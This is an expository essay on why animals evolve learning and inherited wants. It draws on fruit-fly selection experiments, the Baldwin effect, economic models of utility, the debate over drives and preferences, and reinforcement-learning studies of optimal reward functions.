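Dunlap and Stephens set out to vary fixity and reliability independently in fruit flies. Dunlap-Lehtilä's doctoral dissertation, *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory* (2009), reports that after 30 generations, whether learning or non-learning evolved depended on the combination of the two, as the inequality predicts. Raising reliability from 0.6 to 0.8 can change which strategy wins for an animal whose inherited choice is right 70% of the time, but not for one whose inherited choice is right 95% of the time.

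In their second experiment, they studied why animals learn some things more easily than others. In 1966, the psychologists John Garcia and Robert Koelling found that rats learned to avoid a sweet solution if sickness followed drinking it, but not if an electric shock did. Psychologists call this prepared learning. One explanation is that, over the history of the species, taste has been a good sign of what will make a rat ill but a poor sign of what will hurt its feet.

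Dunlap and Stephens recreated a history of this kind in the laboratory. For 40 generations, they kept populations of flies in conditions where smell, colour, both or neither reliably indicated which surface would taste bad. Dunlap-Lehtilä reports that flies from populations where smell had been reliable learned better about smells than about colours, while those from populations where colour had been reliable learned better about colours. When the study appeared in a journal in 2014, Dunlap told UMSL (2014), her university's news site, that the key variable was the "statistical reliability of the association between stimulus, action and consequence". *Origins of Knowledge*, a review of what newly hatched and newborn animals know, also takes the experiment as support for the view that the associations a species has met in its past shape its learning.

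The experiment shows that learning depends on something staying the same. The kind of cue that flies could trust stayed constant from generation to generation, and a population can adapt to that even if the particular smell to avoid is different every time. If the trustworthy kind of cue had changed at random between generations, selection could not have favoured attention to one kind over the other.

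### Better learning in a constant environment

The inequality seems to imply that learning will not evolve if the same choice is always right. Mery and Kawecki (2004), in *The Effect of Learning on Experimental Evolution of Resource Preference in Drosophila*, tested this with the same cages and jellies. They bred two sets of populations only from eggs laid on the orange jelly, and two others only from eggs laid on the pineapple. For one set of each pair, the wrong fruit contained quinine during the first period, as in the earlier experiment, so the flies could learn which fruit to avoid. The other set never met quinine and could only evolve an inherited preference. In a fifth set, the control, the correct fruit alternated and there was no quinine. Each set began with eight populations, and selection continued for 47 generations.

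By generation 46, both sets of populations with the opportunity to learn had evolved better learning, although the correct fruit had never changed (perfect fixity). None of the other populations responded detectably to training.

This contradicts the inequality less than it seems to, because p is how often an animal's inherited choice is right, which equals the fixity only if the population has already evolved the best inherited choice. At the start of the experiment, the flies laid 58% of their eggs on orange. Where pineapple was always correct, p was only 0.42, and even rather poor learning could improve on that. Daniel Papaj's 1994 model predicted something like this, with learning favoured as long as the inherited response falls short of the best one.

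On this account, the benefit of learning should disappear once nearly all naive flies choose correctly. But after almost 50 generations, the populations were still far from that point and had largely stopped moving towards it. Mery and Kawecki suggest that a perfect inherited preference may be difficult or impossible for these flies to evolve, in which case learning could remain useful indefinitely. A poor inherited choice could therefore result from a lack of suitable genetic variation as well as from a changing environment.

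### The Baldwin effect

The same experiment also tested the Baldwin effect, an older idea about how learning affects evolution. In 1896 the psychologist James Mark Baldwin and two other writers independently proposed that individuals who adjust to new conditions during their lives give selection time to produce an inherited version of the adjustment. Biologists now use the name rather loosely.

Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan simulated the idea on a computer in 1987. Their organisms had 20 switches, and only one combination of settings gave any benefit. If genes fix all the switches, evolution has to find one combination among about a million, and an organism with 19 correct settings does no better than one with none. Suppose instead that genes set ten switches correctly and the organism tries random settings for the other ten during its life. Only 1,024 combinations remain, and an organism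 with 1,000 tries has about a 62% chance of finding the right one. Organisms born with more switches set correctly tend to find it sooner and so leave more offspring. Learning therefore lets selection favour a partly correct genome over a wholly wrong one.

Other theorists have argued the opposite, that learning weakens selection on inherited preferences. If animals can learn the right behaviour whatever their genes, those with good inherited preferences will leave no more offspring than the rest. Both arguments can be right. Suppose that, before learning, one fly has a 50% chance of choosing correctly and another has a 60% chance. If learning raises both to 70%, the difference between them disappears and selection cannot act on it. If learning raises the first to 52% and the second to 72%, the difference doubles, and the better inherited preference will spread faster than it would have without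 learning.

In Mery and Kawecki's flies, the chance to learn had opposite effects on inherited preferences for the two fruits. Where orange was correct, populations with the chance to learn evolved a weaker inherited preference for orange than populations without it. Where pineapple was correct, they evolved a stronger inherited preference for pineapple. At generation 46, untrained flies in all four surviving pineapple populations with quinine, which gave them the chance to learn, laid between 45% and 52% of their eggs on pineapple. In the pineapple populations without quinine, the range was 41% to 43%, hardly more than the controls' 40% or so, despite 46 generations of selection for pineapple.

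Mery and Kawecki offer several explanations. Learning might have helped most in the flies that already leaned towards pineapple, as in the second half of the example above. Female flies also prefer to lay eggs where others have laid. In a population that mostly prefers orange, a rare fly with an inherited taste for pineapple may lay on orange with the others, so selection has little chance to favour her. If quinine drives some of the others to pineapple, she can act on her preference.

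The flies in the pineapple populations had ancestors that met bitter orange in every generation, yet training them to avoid orange had no detectable effect in the third period, the one that counted for breeding. They responded only to training against pineapple, which was of no use to them. This is a problem for all these explanations, because if the flies were not learning to avoid orange during the experiment, it is hard to see how learning could have accelerated anything. Perhaps a few did learn, but too few to show up in the averages, or perhaps the response to the two fruits was more even in earlier generations. The evidence for acceleration was also weaker than the evidence for slowing, because only half the populations in each pineapple set had survived the insecticide. The flies show that neither effect is universal, but it is still unclear why the fruits differed.

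### How fast, and how noisy

Simulations can cover hundreds of combinations of conditions, far more than breeding experiments, which can cover only a few. *Environmental variability and network structure determine the optimal plasticity mechanisms* (Giannakakis, Khajehabdollahi and Levina, 2023) simulates agents that meet foods made of different mixtures of ingredients. Each agent predicts a food's value, receives its true value plus random noise, and adjusts its estimate of each ingredient. The environment switches at random between two states, and in the most extreme version every nourishing ingredient becomes as poisonous as it was nourishing.

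The agents start life with estimates halfway between the two states, which is the best inherited guess. The rule for adjusting these estimates evolves, including its learning rate, the α of the earlier Q-learning example. In each generation, the program keeps the best tenth of the agents and replaces the rest with slightly altered copies of that tenth.

When the world almost never switched between its two states, the agents evolved a low learning rate, so they adjusted slowly but stably. As switches became more common, the rate rose steeply, peaked, then declined, eventually to zero. Noisier feedback also lowered the rate. When the two states were fairly similar and the noise was strong, the agents again evolved not to learn and kept their inherited estimates for life.

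A simple case shows why ignoring experience can be the best policy. Suppose an ingredient is worth +1 in one state and −1 in the other, and an agent's penalty is the square of its error. An agent that always predicts 0 has a penalty of 1. An agent that predicts either +1 or −1 has no penalty when it is right and a penalty of 4 when it is wrong. If it is right with probability q, its average penalty is 4(1 − q), which is below 1 only if q exceeds 0.75. Experience that is right 70% of the time would help an agent choose between two fruits, but here an agent that trusts it completely does worse than one that ignores it. An agent can do better by moving its estimate only part of the way, as it does with a low learning rate.

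Giannakakis and colleagues also let agents move and search for food, so the agents had to evolve steering as well as learning. The agents' learning rate again grew with the difference between the two states, and it fell when switches became frequent. The results match those of the fly experiments on reliability, and also show that the size of a change matters as well as its frequency.

A different kind of model supports the same conclusion. Eliassen (2009) modelled animals that feed in patches and must decide when to leave one for another. Learners were compared with animals that followed a fixed inherited rule and with animals that had perfect information without having to gather it. Learning was most efficient when encounters with food gave a reliable estimate of a patch's quality and conditions changed little or not at all over time. Eliassen treats the efficiency of learning and its value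 as separate quantities, because an efficient learner may still gain little if a fixed rule would have done nearly as well.

### Complexity without change

Most of these models compare a learner with an animal that has a single inherited response. But an animal with inherited conditional rules, like the water flea's, can cope with much change during its life without learning. Dridi and Lehmann (2015), in *Environmental complexity favors the evolution of learning*, therefore asked what would favour learning over inherited flexibility. They concluded that learning is favoured when an animal has to deal with many different situations.

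In their model, an animal may meet any of N situations, and each has a correct response that never changes, either within a lifetime or between generations. The animal has m memory slots. It can use g of them for inherited responses, one per situation, and keeps the rest for responses that it learns and later forgets. Its average payoff is

f(g) = P<sub>I</sub>π<sub>C</sub> + (1 − P<sub>I</sub>)[P<sub>L</sub>π<sub>L</sub> + (1 − P<sub>L</sub>)π<sub>U</sub>]

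P<sub>I</sub> = g/N is the probability that the animal has an inherited response to the present situation. P<sub>L</sub> is the probability that an animal without an inherited response has a learned one in memory. The payoffs are π<sub>C</sub> for a correct inherited response, π<sub>L</sub> for a learned response, which may be imperfect, and π<sub>U</sub> for a guess.

Suppose these payoffs are 1, 0.9 and 0.5, and the animal has 20 slots. If there are only 20 situations, it can inherit the correct response to each and average 1, which no learner can match. If there are 1,000, its inherited responses cover just 2% of the situations it meets, and it averages 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.51.

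Now suppose the animal uses all 20 slots for learning. In the model, it will then forget any situation it has not met in the last 20 steps, one step for each learning slot. If situations come in batches of five, with a 1% chance of a new batch at each step, the animal will remember the present situation about 94% of the time, and its average payoff will be about 0.88. But if the 1,000 situations come in random order, it will remember the present one only about 2% of the time, and its average payoff will be about 0.508, slightly worse than with inherited responses. Complexity favours learning only if an animal meets the same few situations repeatedly for a while.

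Learning can be an advantage even when the environment does not change between generations. In Mery and Kawecki's pineapple populations, it helped because the flies had not evolved the right inherited choice. In Dridi and Lehmann's model, it helps because the animal can hold too few inherited responses, although those it has are perfect.

How far this applies to real animals depends on the model's assumption that each situation takes up its own slot. A single inherited response can cover a huge number of situations if they have something in common. For example, a fly with a general dislike of bitterness does not need a separate inherited response to every bitter plant. Dridi and Lehmann do make some assumptions that count against learning, in particular that their animals have no long-term memory. But we can learn little from the model about environments where a few general rules would be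 enough.

### The flies' dislike of quinine did not evolve

In all of this work, selection acted on learned choice, and none of it shows selection for reward revision. The 2002 fly experiment provides some direct evidence that the relevant part of the reward function stayed the same. The flies laid less than 3% of their eggs on the bitter jelly in the first generation, and this avoidance did not change as the experiment went on. When Mery trained flies for over five hours, the control flies had almost exactly the same preference as the experimental ones. He concludes that quinine was equally effective as a reinforcer in both groups. The experimental flies had evolved to learn faster and remember longer, but the innate negative reward they learned from worked as it had in their ancestors.

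Learned value is enough to explain the effect of training, without assuming that pineapple had become unpleasant in its own right to the trained flies. The effect was typically weaker in the third period than in the second, as one would expect if the flies were forgetting a prediction or finding out that the jelly was no longer bitter.

The simulations do not test reward revision either. In the simulations by Giannakakis and colleagues, agents evolved a rule for predicting the worth of food. The rule corrects the prediction in proportion to the difference between actual and predicted worth, much like the bracketed error in Q-learning. The program supplied the actual worth, and the agents could evolve only how they used it. In Dridi and Lehmann's model, the payoffs are likewise fixed, and the animal learns how to obtain them.

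To select for reward revision, an experimenter would have to make an inherited reward misleading. For example, larvae might thrive on bitter fruit in some generations and die on it in others, and flies could learn which kind of generation they were in from some other experience early in life. The inequality would still apply, with p now being how often the inherited dislike of bitterness led flies to the right place, and q how often a revised one did. In the 2002 experiment, an inherited dislike of quinine was always right, because bitterness marked the wrong fruit in every generation. Only the correct fruit changed from one generation to the next, so an inherited preference for a fruit was right half the time.

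## Why selection would pass down wants and not only actions

The flies in Mery and Kawecki's experiments inherited a dislike of quinine and used it to learn which fruit to avoid. A fly could instead inherit only actions, such as laying its eggs on orange. Or it could inherit a single want, for surviving descendants, and work out that this requires food, mates and fruit without quinine. Animals seem to inherit wants for things that help to produce descendants, such as food, warmth and sex. A few economists have tried to explain this mathematically.

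Some models use a *utility function*, which gives each outcome a number. The agent prefers outcomes with higher numbers. In these models, an inherited utility function plays much the same role as an inherited reward function. It sets how much an outcome is worth, but the individual has to find out how to get it.

### Old outcomes and new gambles

An inherited action is enough when the same choice is always right and selection has had time to favour it. Robson (2001), in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, considers an individual facing a two-armed bandit, a choice between two new options that pay out at random with probabilities it does not know. For an animal, these might be two places to look for food. If no ancestor ever visited either place, selection cannot have favoured going to one of them. But its ancestors all ate, so selection can have shaped how much it values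 a given amount of food.

Vromen's *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis* describes the simple rule that Robson's individual follows. The individual alternates between two options and keeps a running total of how much more utility one has produced than the other. Once the lead passes a preset threshold, the individual takes the leading option from then on. It needs no beliefs about probabilities. Robson proved that such a rule leads to the evolutionarily best behaviour whatever the probabilities, provided that the utility of each outcome comes from the expected offspring it produces.

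Suppose that finding 4 units of food in a day adds 0.02 to an animal's expected offspring, 10 units add 0.03, and an empty stomach adds nothing. One place always yields 4 units a day. The other yields 10 units on half the days and nothing on the rest. The steady place is better because it adds 0.02 a day, while the risky one adds 0.015 on average. If the animal stopped comparing after one day at each place, it would choose wrongly half the time. A higher threshold makes it compare for longer, and after 100 days at each place the steady one will be ahead by about 0.5.

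The risky place provides more food, 5 units a day on average, so an animal whose utility was simply the amount of food would settle there and leave fewer offspring. This illustrates the other half of Robson's result, that any rule that chooses correctly among all possible gambles must choose *as if* the individual's utility for each outcome were the expected number of offspring from it. A rule whose utilities differ from expected offspring in more than their unit and zero point will choose wrongly between some pair of gambles.

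The result counts against the idea that a changing world requires animals to learn new wants, because a fixed utility function is enough even when the places and their yields are unlike anything an ancestor met.

Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, extend the argument to animals that need a mixed diet. Such an animal divides its time among several foods and chooses where to look for each. The chance of finding a food in a given place changes too quickly for selection to act on, but the animal can observe it. The effect of diet on the number of offspring stays much the same over many generations, and no animal could easily discover it alone. The best arrangement is then for the animal to inherit a utility function that matches this effect and to decide for itself where to search. Robson and Robalino compare evolution to the owner of a firm and the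 animal to a manager who knows more about daily business, though the actual mechanism is that lineages with more suitable wants leave more descendants.

### Too few offspring to learn from

Even if utility ought to match expected offspring, Robson and Robalino argue that animals need to value food for itself, not only as a means to offspring, because an animal has too few offspring to learn from. In a population of stable size, a couple leaves two on average.

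They give an example with two options, A and B. A produces two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3. For B, the probabilities are reversed. An animal that cares only about offspring tries each option once, then sticks with whichever produced more, or picks at random if they tie. It will settle on B, the worse option, a third of the time, while an animal with an inherited liking for A never will.

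After committing to A, an animal has 5/3 offspring on average, or about 1.67. The experimenter averages (2/3 × 5/3) + (1/3 × 4/3), or about 1.56. If this difference recurred for 20 generations, the lineage with the inherited liking would end up about four times as large as the other. More trials would not help the experimenter much. After trying each option three times, it would still choose wrongly 21% of the time, and it would already have had nine offspring on average during those trials.

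A forager gets feedback from food far more often than from reproduction. It may eat several times a day, so it can compare two feeding places within weeks, as long as it does not have to learn from its own reproductive success that eating is worthwhile.

### Appetites that make up for ignorance

Rare feedback would matter less to an animal that already understood how its actions led to descendants. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, show that an animal with perfect understanding would do best to value only descendants. Liking food for its own sake would only make it eat when eating was a mistake. On their account, we like food and sex for their own sake because these likings compensate for our misjudgements.

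Samuelson and Swinkels argue that selection shapes likings instead of improving judgement because likings are much easier to adjust. A mutation can make an animal slightly fonder of carrots, and the liking will spread if carrots are good for it, however complicated the reason. Building in knowledge of vitamin A and all its effects on the body would require a far more elaborate change to the brain. An animal also couldn't work out the link between a particular nutrient and healthy births quickly enough by trial and error.

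In their model, an animal decides once whether to accept an option, such as a meal that is risky to get. It survives to reproduce with probability p if it eats and q if it does not. It estimates both from what it perceives, and has to use the same inherited rule for interpreting both kinds of evidence. Surviving to reproduce is worth 1 to the animal, and eating is worth an extra y. It therefore eats if

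(estimate of p) + y > (estimate of q)

The best value of y makes the animal undecided exactly when eating and not eating are, on average, equally good for its chances. If its estimates are already right in those cases, the best value is zero.

In one of Samuelson and Swinkels's examples, an animal has a chance p of surviving to reproduce if it eats and a chance q if it doesn't. It judges p perfectly, and p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The true q is always 1/3, but the animal's estimate of q is uninformative and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Suppose p is 0.5 and the animal estimates q at 0.7. If y, the extra weight it gives to eating, is 0, it goes hungry and its real chance is only 0.33. Samuelson and Swinkels calculate that the best y is 1/3. The animal then compares 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83 with 0.7, and eats.

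The animal's appetite will sometimes lead it to eat when it shouldn't. Suppose eating gives it a 20% chance of surviving to reproduce, and it estimates its chance without the meal at 40%. Without an appetite it would rightly refuse, but with one it eats. Averaged over all cases, though, appetite does more good than harm. The animal survives to reproduce 50% of the time with no appetite (y = 0) and 52.5% of the time with y = 1/3. If it knew that q was 1/3, it would survive to reproduce 55.6% of the time without any appetite, so appetite recovers a little under half of what the animal loses by not knowing q.

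An extra liking for food changes what an animal does only when the animal is nearly undecided, so its errors in close cases matter more than its average error. Suppose the true advantage of eating is always 0.1 plus half the animal's estimate of that advantage. If it estimates 0.6, it is too optimistic, because the true advantage is 0.4. If it estimates −0.1, it refuses food that it should eat, because the true advantage is 0.05. Even if most of its estimates are near 0.6, so that it overrates eating on average, it does best with an extra liking worth 0.2, which makes it eat whenever the true advantage is positive.

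In this formula, the best strength for a liking increases as the animal's estimates become less informative. Samuelson and Swinkels mention blinking, which people can put off for only a few seconds. People are unlikely to have reliable information that not blinking is a good idea.

Their main interest is temptation. Suppose that the dangers of hunting change from year to year in ways a hunter can observe, while the risk of famine stays roughly constant over many generations. The hunter is probably right when he thinks a trip is too dangerous, but he is more likely to be wrong when he sees no need to eat the steak in front of him because food is plentiful. A greater liking for steak would correct this mistake but also send him on dangerous trips more often. Both decisions improve if he instead feels worse when he leaves a visible steak uneaten, because this feeling doesn't affect whether he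 goes hunting. His desire for steak will then depend on whether it is in front of him, although the utility function that produces the desire never changes.

Korb and Brumley (2015), in *The Evolution of Utility, Or Why Is Sex Fun?*, accept this general account but reject what they take to be one of its conclusions, that how much we like something is unrelated to how much it contributes to fitness. They suggest that feelings evolved before the ability to predict, when animals that liked what was bad for them would have died out. This is speculative but plausible. However, Samuelson and Swinkels do not seem to hold the view that Korb and Brumley reject, since they expect options that contribute a lot to fitness to have high utility.

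### How strong should a want be?

*Biology and the Arguments of Utility* (Rayo and Robson, 2012) treats inheritance and experience as two imperfect sources of information. Selection can shape wants to fit lasting facts, such as the energy in fatty food, but only the animal can observe local facts, such as the position and strength of its prey.

Imagine that an animal has to choose an amount x of something, and that its fitness falls with the square of the distance between x and the best amount. Let s be the best guess from ancestral experience and t the animal's own estimate. Ideally it would choose a weighted average, λs + (1 − λ)t, where λ is between 0 and 1 and is higher the more precise the ancestral guess is compared with the animal's. The animal doesn't know s, but Rayo and Robson prove that it will choose the ideal amount anyway if it inherits the utility function

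U = fitness − [λ/(1 − λ)](x − s)²

and maximises its expected utility in the light of t. The added term makes amounts far from s unattractive.

If s = 10, t = 16 and λ = 0.75, the added term has a weight of 3 and the animal chooses 11.5. If λ is 0.25, the weight falls to 1/3 and the animal chooses 14.5, much closer to its own estimate. The weight equals the variance of the animal's estimate divided by the variance of the ancestral one, so the inherited want should be stronger when the animal knows less.

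The two abstracts of a later version of the paper differ on what determines the strength of a preference. In one, Rayo and Robson conclude that it depends on both how much the outcome matters and how ignorant the agent is of the outcome's significance. In the revised abstract, they write as if ignorance alone determined it. The first, more cautious wording fits the example better, because if every error reduced fitness by twice as much, the added term would have to double too.

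They illustrate the idea with a hike across Baffin Island, in Arctic Canada. Hikers worry more about polar bears than about rivers, even though the rivers are more dangerous overall because there are so many to cross. A strong inherited fear of polar bears rarely stops hikers from doing something useful, because they hardly ever have a good reason to approach one. But they often have good reasons to cross a river, and their judgement of the water ahead is a better guide than a general fear of rivers.

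Rayo and Robson apply a similar argument to monkeys, which have no inborn fear of snakes but readily acquire one by watching another monkey act afraid. Teaching them to fear flowers in the same way is much harder. The model implies that a monkey should respond more strongly to how others react to snakes if ancestral information about snakes is precise. The fear could be reward revision, if the monkey comes to dislike snakes as such, or learned value, if it comes to predict that snakes lead to harm.

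The model does not show that inheriting wants is better than inheriting actions. Rayo and Robson point out that an automaton with the right inherited response to every local condition would make exactly the same choices as an animal with inherited wants. So would an animal born with all the ancestral information and a desire only for offspring. They reject both as unrealistic, but accept that we may have wants instead because of a harmless accident of history. Robson's bandit gives a better reason to doubt that inherited actions could be enough, because selection cannot have produced a response to every new gamble.

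### Vromen's objections

Vromen thinks Robson assumes what he sets out to explain. The individuals in the bandit model already have utilities and enough memory to keep a running total over a long series of trials. Vromen doubts that our remote ancestors could have done this, and suggests they followed a simpler rule of repeating the last choice if it was satisfying enough and otherwise switching. An animal that follows this rule may never stop switching. If one option satisfies it two-thirds of the time and the other a third of the time, it will spend two-thirds of its time on the better one, however long it lives. Vromen concludes that the model really explains why intelligence is useful.

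The point about memory seems overstated. The Q-learning rule in the opening section stores only one number per option, and even Vromen's forgetful animal does better than chance. But he is right that wants and learning are useful only together. An inherited liking for sugar does not help an animal that cannot adjust its behaviour to get more of it.

Vromen also objects to Robson's comparison. Robson shows that an individual with utilities would outdo one whose every choice is innate, but offers no evidence that our ancestors competed with such creatures. In another paper, Robson argued that inherited choices would take up too much of the brain, because each new item would have to be compared with every existing one, whereas an individual with utilities would need only one new utility. For 100 foods, that is 4,950 comparisons or 100 utilities. Vromen asks why innate choice should work by comparing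 pairs. Many psychologists believe that we have specialised mechanisms that each respond to particular conditions and guide what we learn. These could make behaviour flexible without a general ability to weigh up utilities.

His strongest objection is to Robson's claim that successful individuals *must* have the right utility function. The proof shows only that their choices follow a certain pattern. A creature whose behaviour is entirely innate could in principle show the same pattern without any internal representation of how much an outcome is worth. To find out whether animals have wants in any stronger sense, one has to ask how such representations would benefit them.

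### Drives and preferences

Philosophers have debated this in terms of drives and preferences. A *drive* is an inherited link from a bodily state, such as hunger, to a class of behaviour. A *preference* is an internal ranking of outcomes, or an estimate of their worth, that can guide many different actions. In *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003), Kim Sterelny argued that drives are enough for most animals.

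*The Natural History of Desire* (Spurrett, 2015) explains that Sterelny starts by contrasting motivation with belief. The outside world is full of misleading signals. Some predators, for example, lure fireflies by imitating the flashes of a mate. An animal that relies on a single cue is easy to exploit, so selection can favour combining many cues into something like a belief. The parts of an animal's body have no such conflict, because they all benefit when it reproduces, so selection should make internal signals such as thirst clear and reliable. A thirsty animal can drink, and if it is also hungry, a built-in ranking of drives can settle which comes first. Sterelny thought that humans, our close extinct relatives and perhaps a few other species have preferences as well as drives.

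Spurrett replies that a bodily signal can be unclear even when nothing in the body benefits from deception. Artificial sweeteners trigger receptors whose function is to detect sugar. How salt receptors respond depends partly on how much sodium the body already contains. Our noses have about eight cold receptors for every warm one, while our lips have almost no cold receptors. The brain must therefore combine many signals to judge whether the body needs warming.

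Even with clear signals, an animal would still have to work out what to do. It can deal with cold by shivering, huddling with others or moving somewhere warmer. Most food contains some water, so eating also helps with thirst. The closest waterhole may attract predators, while a safer one is far away. The best choice depends on all of these advantages and drawbacks together, and they change from hour to hour.

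A fixed ranking of needs works well when one need should always come first. For example, a sea slug that is laying eggs releases a hormone that suppresses feeding, so it doesn't eat them. But suppose thirst always outranks hunger, and an animal can go to a pool with 5 units of water or to another with 4 units and plenty of food. It will choose the first pool however much food there is at the second. Spurrett (2018) argues in *The Descent of Preferences* that fixed rankings waste opportunities in this way, and that ranking actions on a common scale of value is one workable way to make such trade-offs, though perhaps not the only one. There is some evidence that brains have such a scale. When experimenters rewarded monkeys with juice for looking at certain targets, activity in the brain areas that control eye movements varied with the expected reward before the monkeys moved their eyes.

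Papineau (2004), in *Friendly Thoughts on the Evolution of Cognition*, doubts that there is a sharp line between drives and preferences. Sterelny held that preferences, unlike drives, do not depend on immediate pleasant feelings. Papineau replies that people who lose their emotional reactions after brain damage can spend half an hour on an everyday choice without reaching a decision. Sterelny also held that preferences can concern the outside world. Papineau argues that drives can too, since the male sex drive aims at fertilisation and not merely at lower hormone levels. He also sees no reason why simple animals should be unable to act on several motives at once, for example by eating while watching for predators.

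The remaining difference on Sterelny's list is that preferences allow animals to learn new wants. Papineau answers that many birds and mammals already do this through secondary reinforcement. An animal that regularly passes a landmark on its way to food comes to value passing it. But he adds that the landmark becomes neutral again if food stops following it. So by the test used earlier, the landmark has learned value but is not a learned reward. Papineau thinks humans can want more kinds of things than other animals mainly because we can recognise more kinds of things.

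Spurrett makes a good case that animals with varied options can do better than a fixed ranking allows, but his disagreement with Sterelny is smaller than it appears. Sterelny required a preference to represent a goal and support planning. Spurrett requires only some internal measure of how good each action is at the moment, and he accepts that a drive signalling how strongly to pursue something may be much the same thing.

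An animal can have preferences of this modest kind without learning new rewards. Spurrett notes that an animal could, in principle, inherit its preferences fully formed and never learn anything. In *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds*, Spurrett argues that preferences may even have evolved before beliefs, and points to reinforcement learning programs that rank actions without a model of how the world works. The simulated animal with the boxes was an example, and its reward function never changed.

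### When food is worth something different

In all of these models, the inherited part of an animal's wants reflects something that stays the same. Robson's result holds however the location and frequency of food change, as long as a given amount of food always produces the same expected number of offspring. In the earlier example, 4 units a day added 0.02 and 10 units added 0.03. If an animal cannot breed on 4 units a day in harsh years, those 4 units add nothing, while 10 units still add 0.03. The risky place is then better, because it adds 0.015 on average and the other place adds nothing. An animal with the old utility function will still choose the other place, even if it compares the two carefully.

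This sort of change could favour reward revision, because the old rewards now train the wrong behaviour. But if harsh years recur and have a dependable sign, such as an early frost, an inherited rule can handle them by making small meals less satisfying after a frost, just as strong salt becomes attractive to a rat that is short of sodium. Rayo and Robson's formula also implies that an inherited want should weaken if the value of its object often changes between generations, because ancestral experience is then a less precise guide to that value. The animal would rely more on its own judgement, without needing a new want.

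Learning what to want could be useful for the remaining changes, which have no dependable inherited sign and which the animal cannot judge well for itself. But the animal would have too few offspring to learn by counting them. It would need a quicker indication of how well it was doing, and either an inherited response to that indication or a way to learn one.

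## Can inherited rewards cope with change on their own?

An animal with a fixed reward function can still change nearly everything it does. It can learn where food grows, what it looks like and how to open it. Whether such learning is enough to cope with change depends mostly on what is changing, though the main rival view holds that it is enough.

### Two things that can happen to a berry

Suppose an animal inherits a reward of 1 for a sweet taste and 0 for a sour one, in a place where sweet berries are nourishing. In its grandparents' day the red berries were sweet, but now the blue ones are. An inherited habit of picking red berries would be useless, but the inherited reward for sweetness still works because the animal only has to try both colours. If we leave out later rewards and take α = 0.5 as before, the value of picking blue rises to 0.5 after one berry and 0.875 after three, while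 the value of picking red stays at 0. If the colours switch again halfway through the animal's life, three sour blue berries lower the value of picking blue to 0.11, and the next red berry raises the value of picking red above that.

This is a *change in route*. The rewarded event is as good for fitness as before, but the animal has to reach it in a different way.

Now suppose the colours stay the same but the sweet berries become poisonous. Sweetness still gives a reward of 1, so the animal learns to find sweet berries as quickly as before, and the better it learns, the more poison it eats. This is a *change in worth*, in which the same event has a different effect on fitness. More experience does not help, because the learning rule corrects predictions of reward, and these are already accurate.

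A second innate signal can solve the problem. If nausea gives a reward of −3, a poisonous sweet berry gives 1 − 3 = −2, and the animal learns to avoid it. Nausea may start long after a meal, but Garcia and Koelling's rats readily connected sickness with a taste. For an animal that likes sweetness and dislikes nausea, poison in the berries is only a change of route, since the animal has to find sweet food that doesn't make it sick. Whether a change is one of route or of worth therefore depends on the whole reward function. Neither signal would teach the animal to avoid a berry that made it infertile without making it feel ill.

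### The best reward an animal could inherit

A fair test of the rival view would use the best possible fixed reward function and not a clumsy one. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, define it as

r* = arg max<sub>r ∈ R</sub> E<sub>M ∼ P</sub> E<sub>h ∼ ⟨A(r), M⟩</sub> [F(h)]

Here A is the animal, including the way it learns, R is the set of reward functions it could inherit, and P is the mix of environments it might be born into. An animal with reward function r lives in an environment M drawn from P. Its life produces a history h, and F(h) is the fitness it achieves. The two Es average this fitness over the ways a life in one environment could go and over the environments. The best reward function, r*, is the one with the highest average fitness.

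One reward function in R rewards fitness itself, for example by giving a reward at each birth. By definition, r* does at least as well as this one, and it can do much better. Singh and colleagues note that rewarding fitness alone would be enough if an animal lived long enough, in a steady environment, to learn the ideal policy. Other rewards help because real learners have short lives and limited senses, much as appetites help in Samuelson and Swinkels's model because animals misjudge their chances.

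*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) presents an earlier version of the framework with a simple example. An animal lives on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. It gains a unit of fitness for every time step on which it is not hungry, and eating keeps hunger away for one step. Drinking adds no fitness, but a thirsty animal cannot eat, and after a drink, thirst has a 10% chance of returning at each step. The corners with food and water change between lives but not within one.

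The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions over lives of 75,000 steps. The best one gave −0.05 when the animal was hungry and thirsty and −0.01 when it was only hungry, so relieving thirst was worth 0.04 even if the animal stayed hungry. Every reward function that did better than the best purely fitness-based one also penalised thirst. If the penalty was too large, though, the animal spent so much time avoiding thirst that it ate too little. The search found a reward for water because water was useful in every environment, but each animal had to learn where the water was because its location differed between environments.

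### When food arrives halfway through life

The 2010 experiments included a harder test, using the two boxes from the opening section. An animal could eat from a box only while its lid was half open, and the boxes were in different corners from one life to the next. In one condition, lives lasted 10,000 steps and closed boxes contained food throughout. In the other, lives lasted 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first half, so nothing an animal did during that half could directly add to its fitness.

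Singh and colleagues tested about 54,000 reward functions. In the late-food condition, the best fitness-based function gave 0.5 just after eating and −0.01 at all other times. The small negative reward made the animal explore, because predictions start close to zero and an action it has tried without success soon looks worse than one it has not tried. Fitness-based functions that gave exactly 0 when the animal was hungry did far worse.

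The best reward function overall gave 0.5 after eating if both boxes were open and 0.3 if only one was. A hungry animal usually got −0.05, but got −0.01 while a box was half open. The difference was small, since an animal that opened a box every ten steps would average −0.046 per step instead of −0.05, but it was enough to make young animals spend their time opening empty boxes. In doing so, they learned the way from one box to the other. When food appeared at step 10,000, they started eating at close to their full rate. Animals with the fitness-based reward still had to learn that opening boxes led to food, and their rate of eating rose only gradually.

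The animals that had played with the boxes also ate from both. An open box takes ten steps on average to close, and the walk to the other box usually takes fewer, so running back and forth yields more food than waiting. Animals with the fitness-based reward mostly stayed near one box. Some other reward functions produced more box-opening than the best one, but animals with those rewards did not take the time to eat.

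Opening a box was worthless to these animals until middle age, when it suddenly became essential. They did not need a new want to cope with this, because the change happened at the same age in every life, and a search over many lives could find a reward function that allowed for it. Fixed rewards can thus prepare an animal even for a drastic change, provided that the same change happened to its ancestors.

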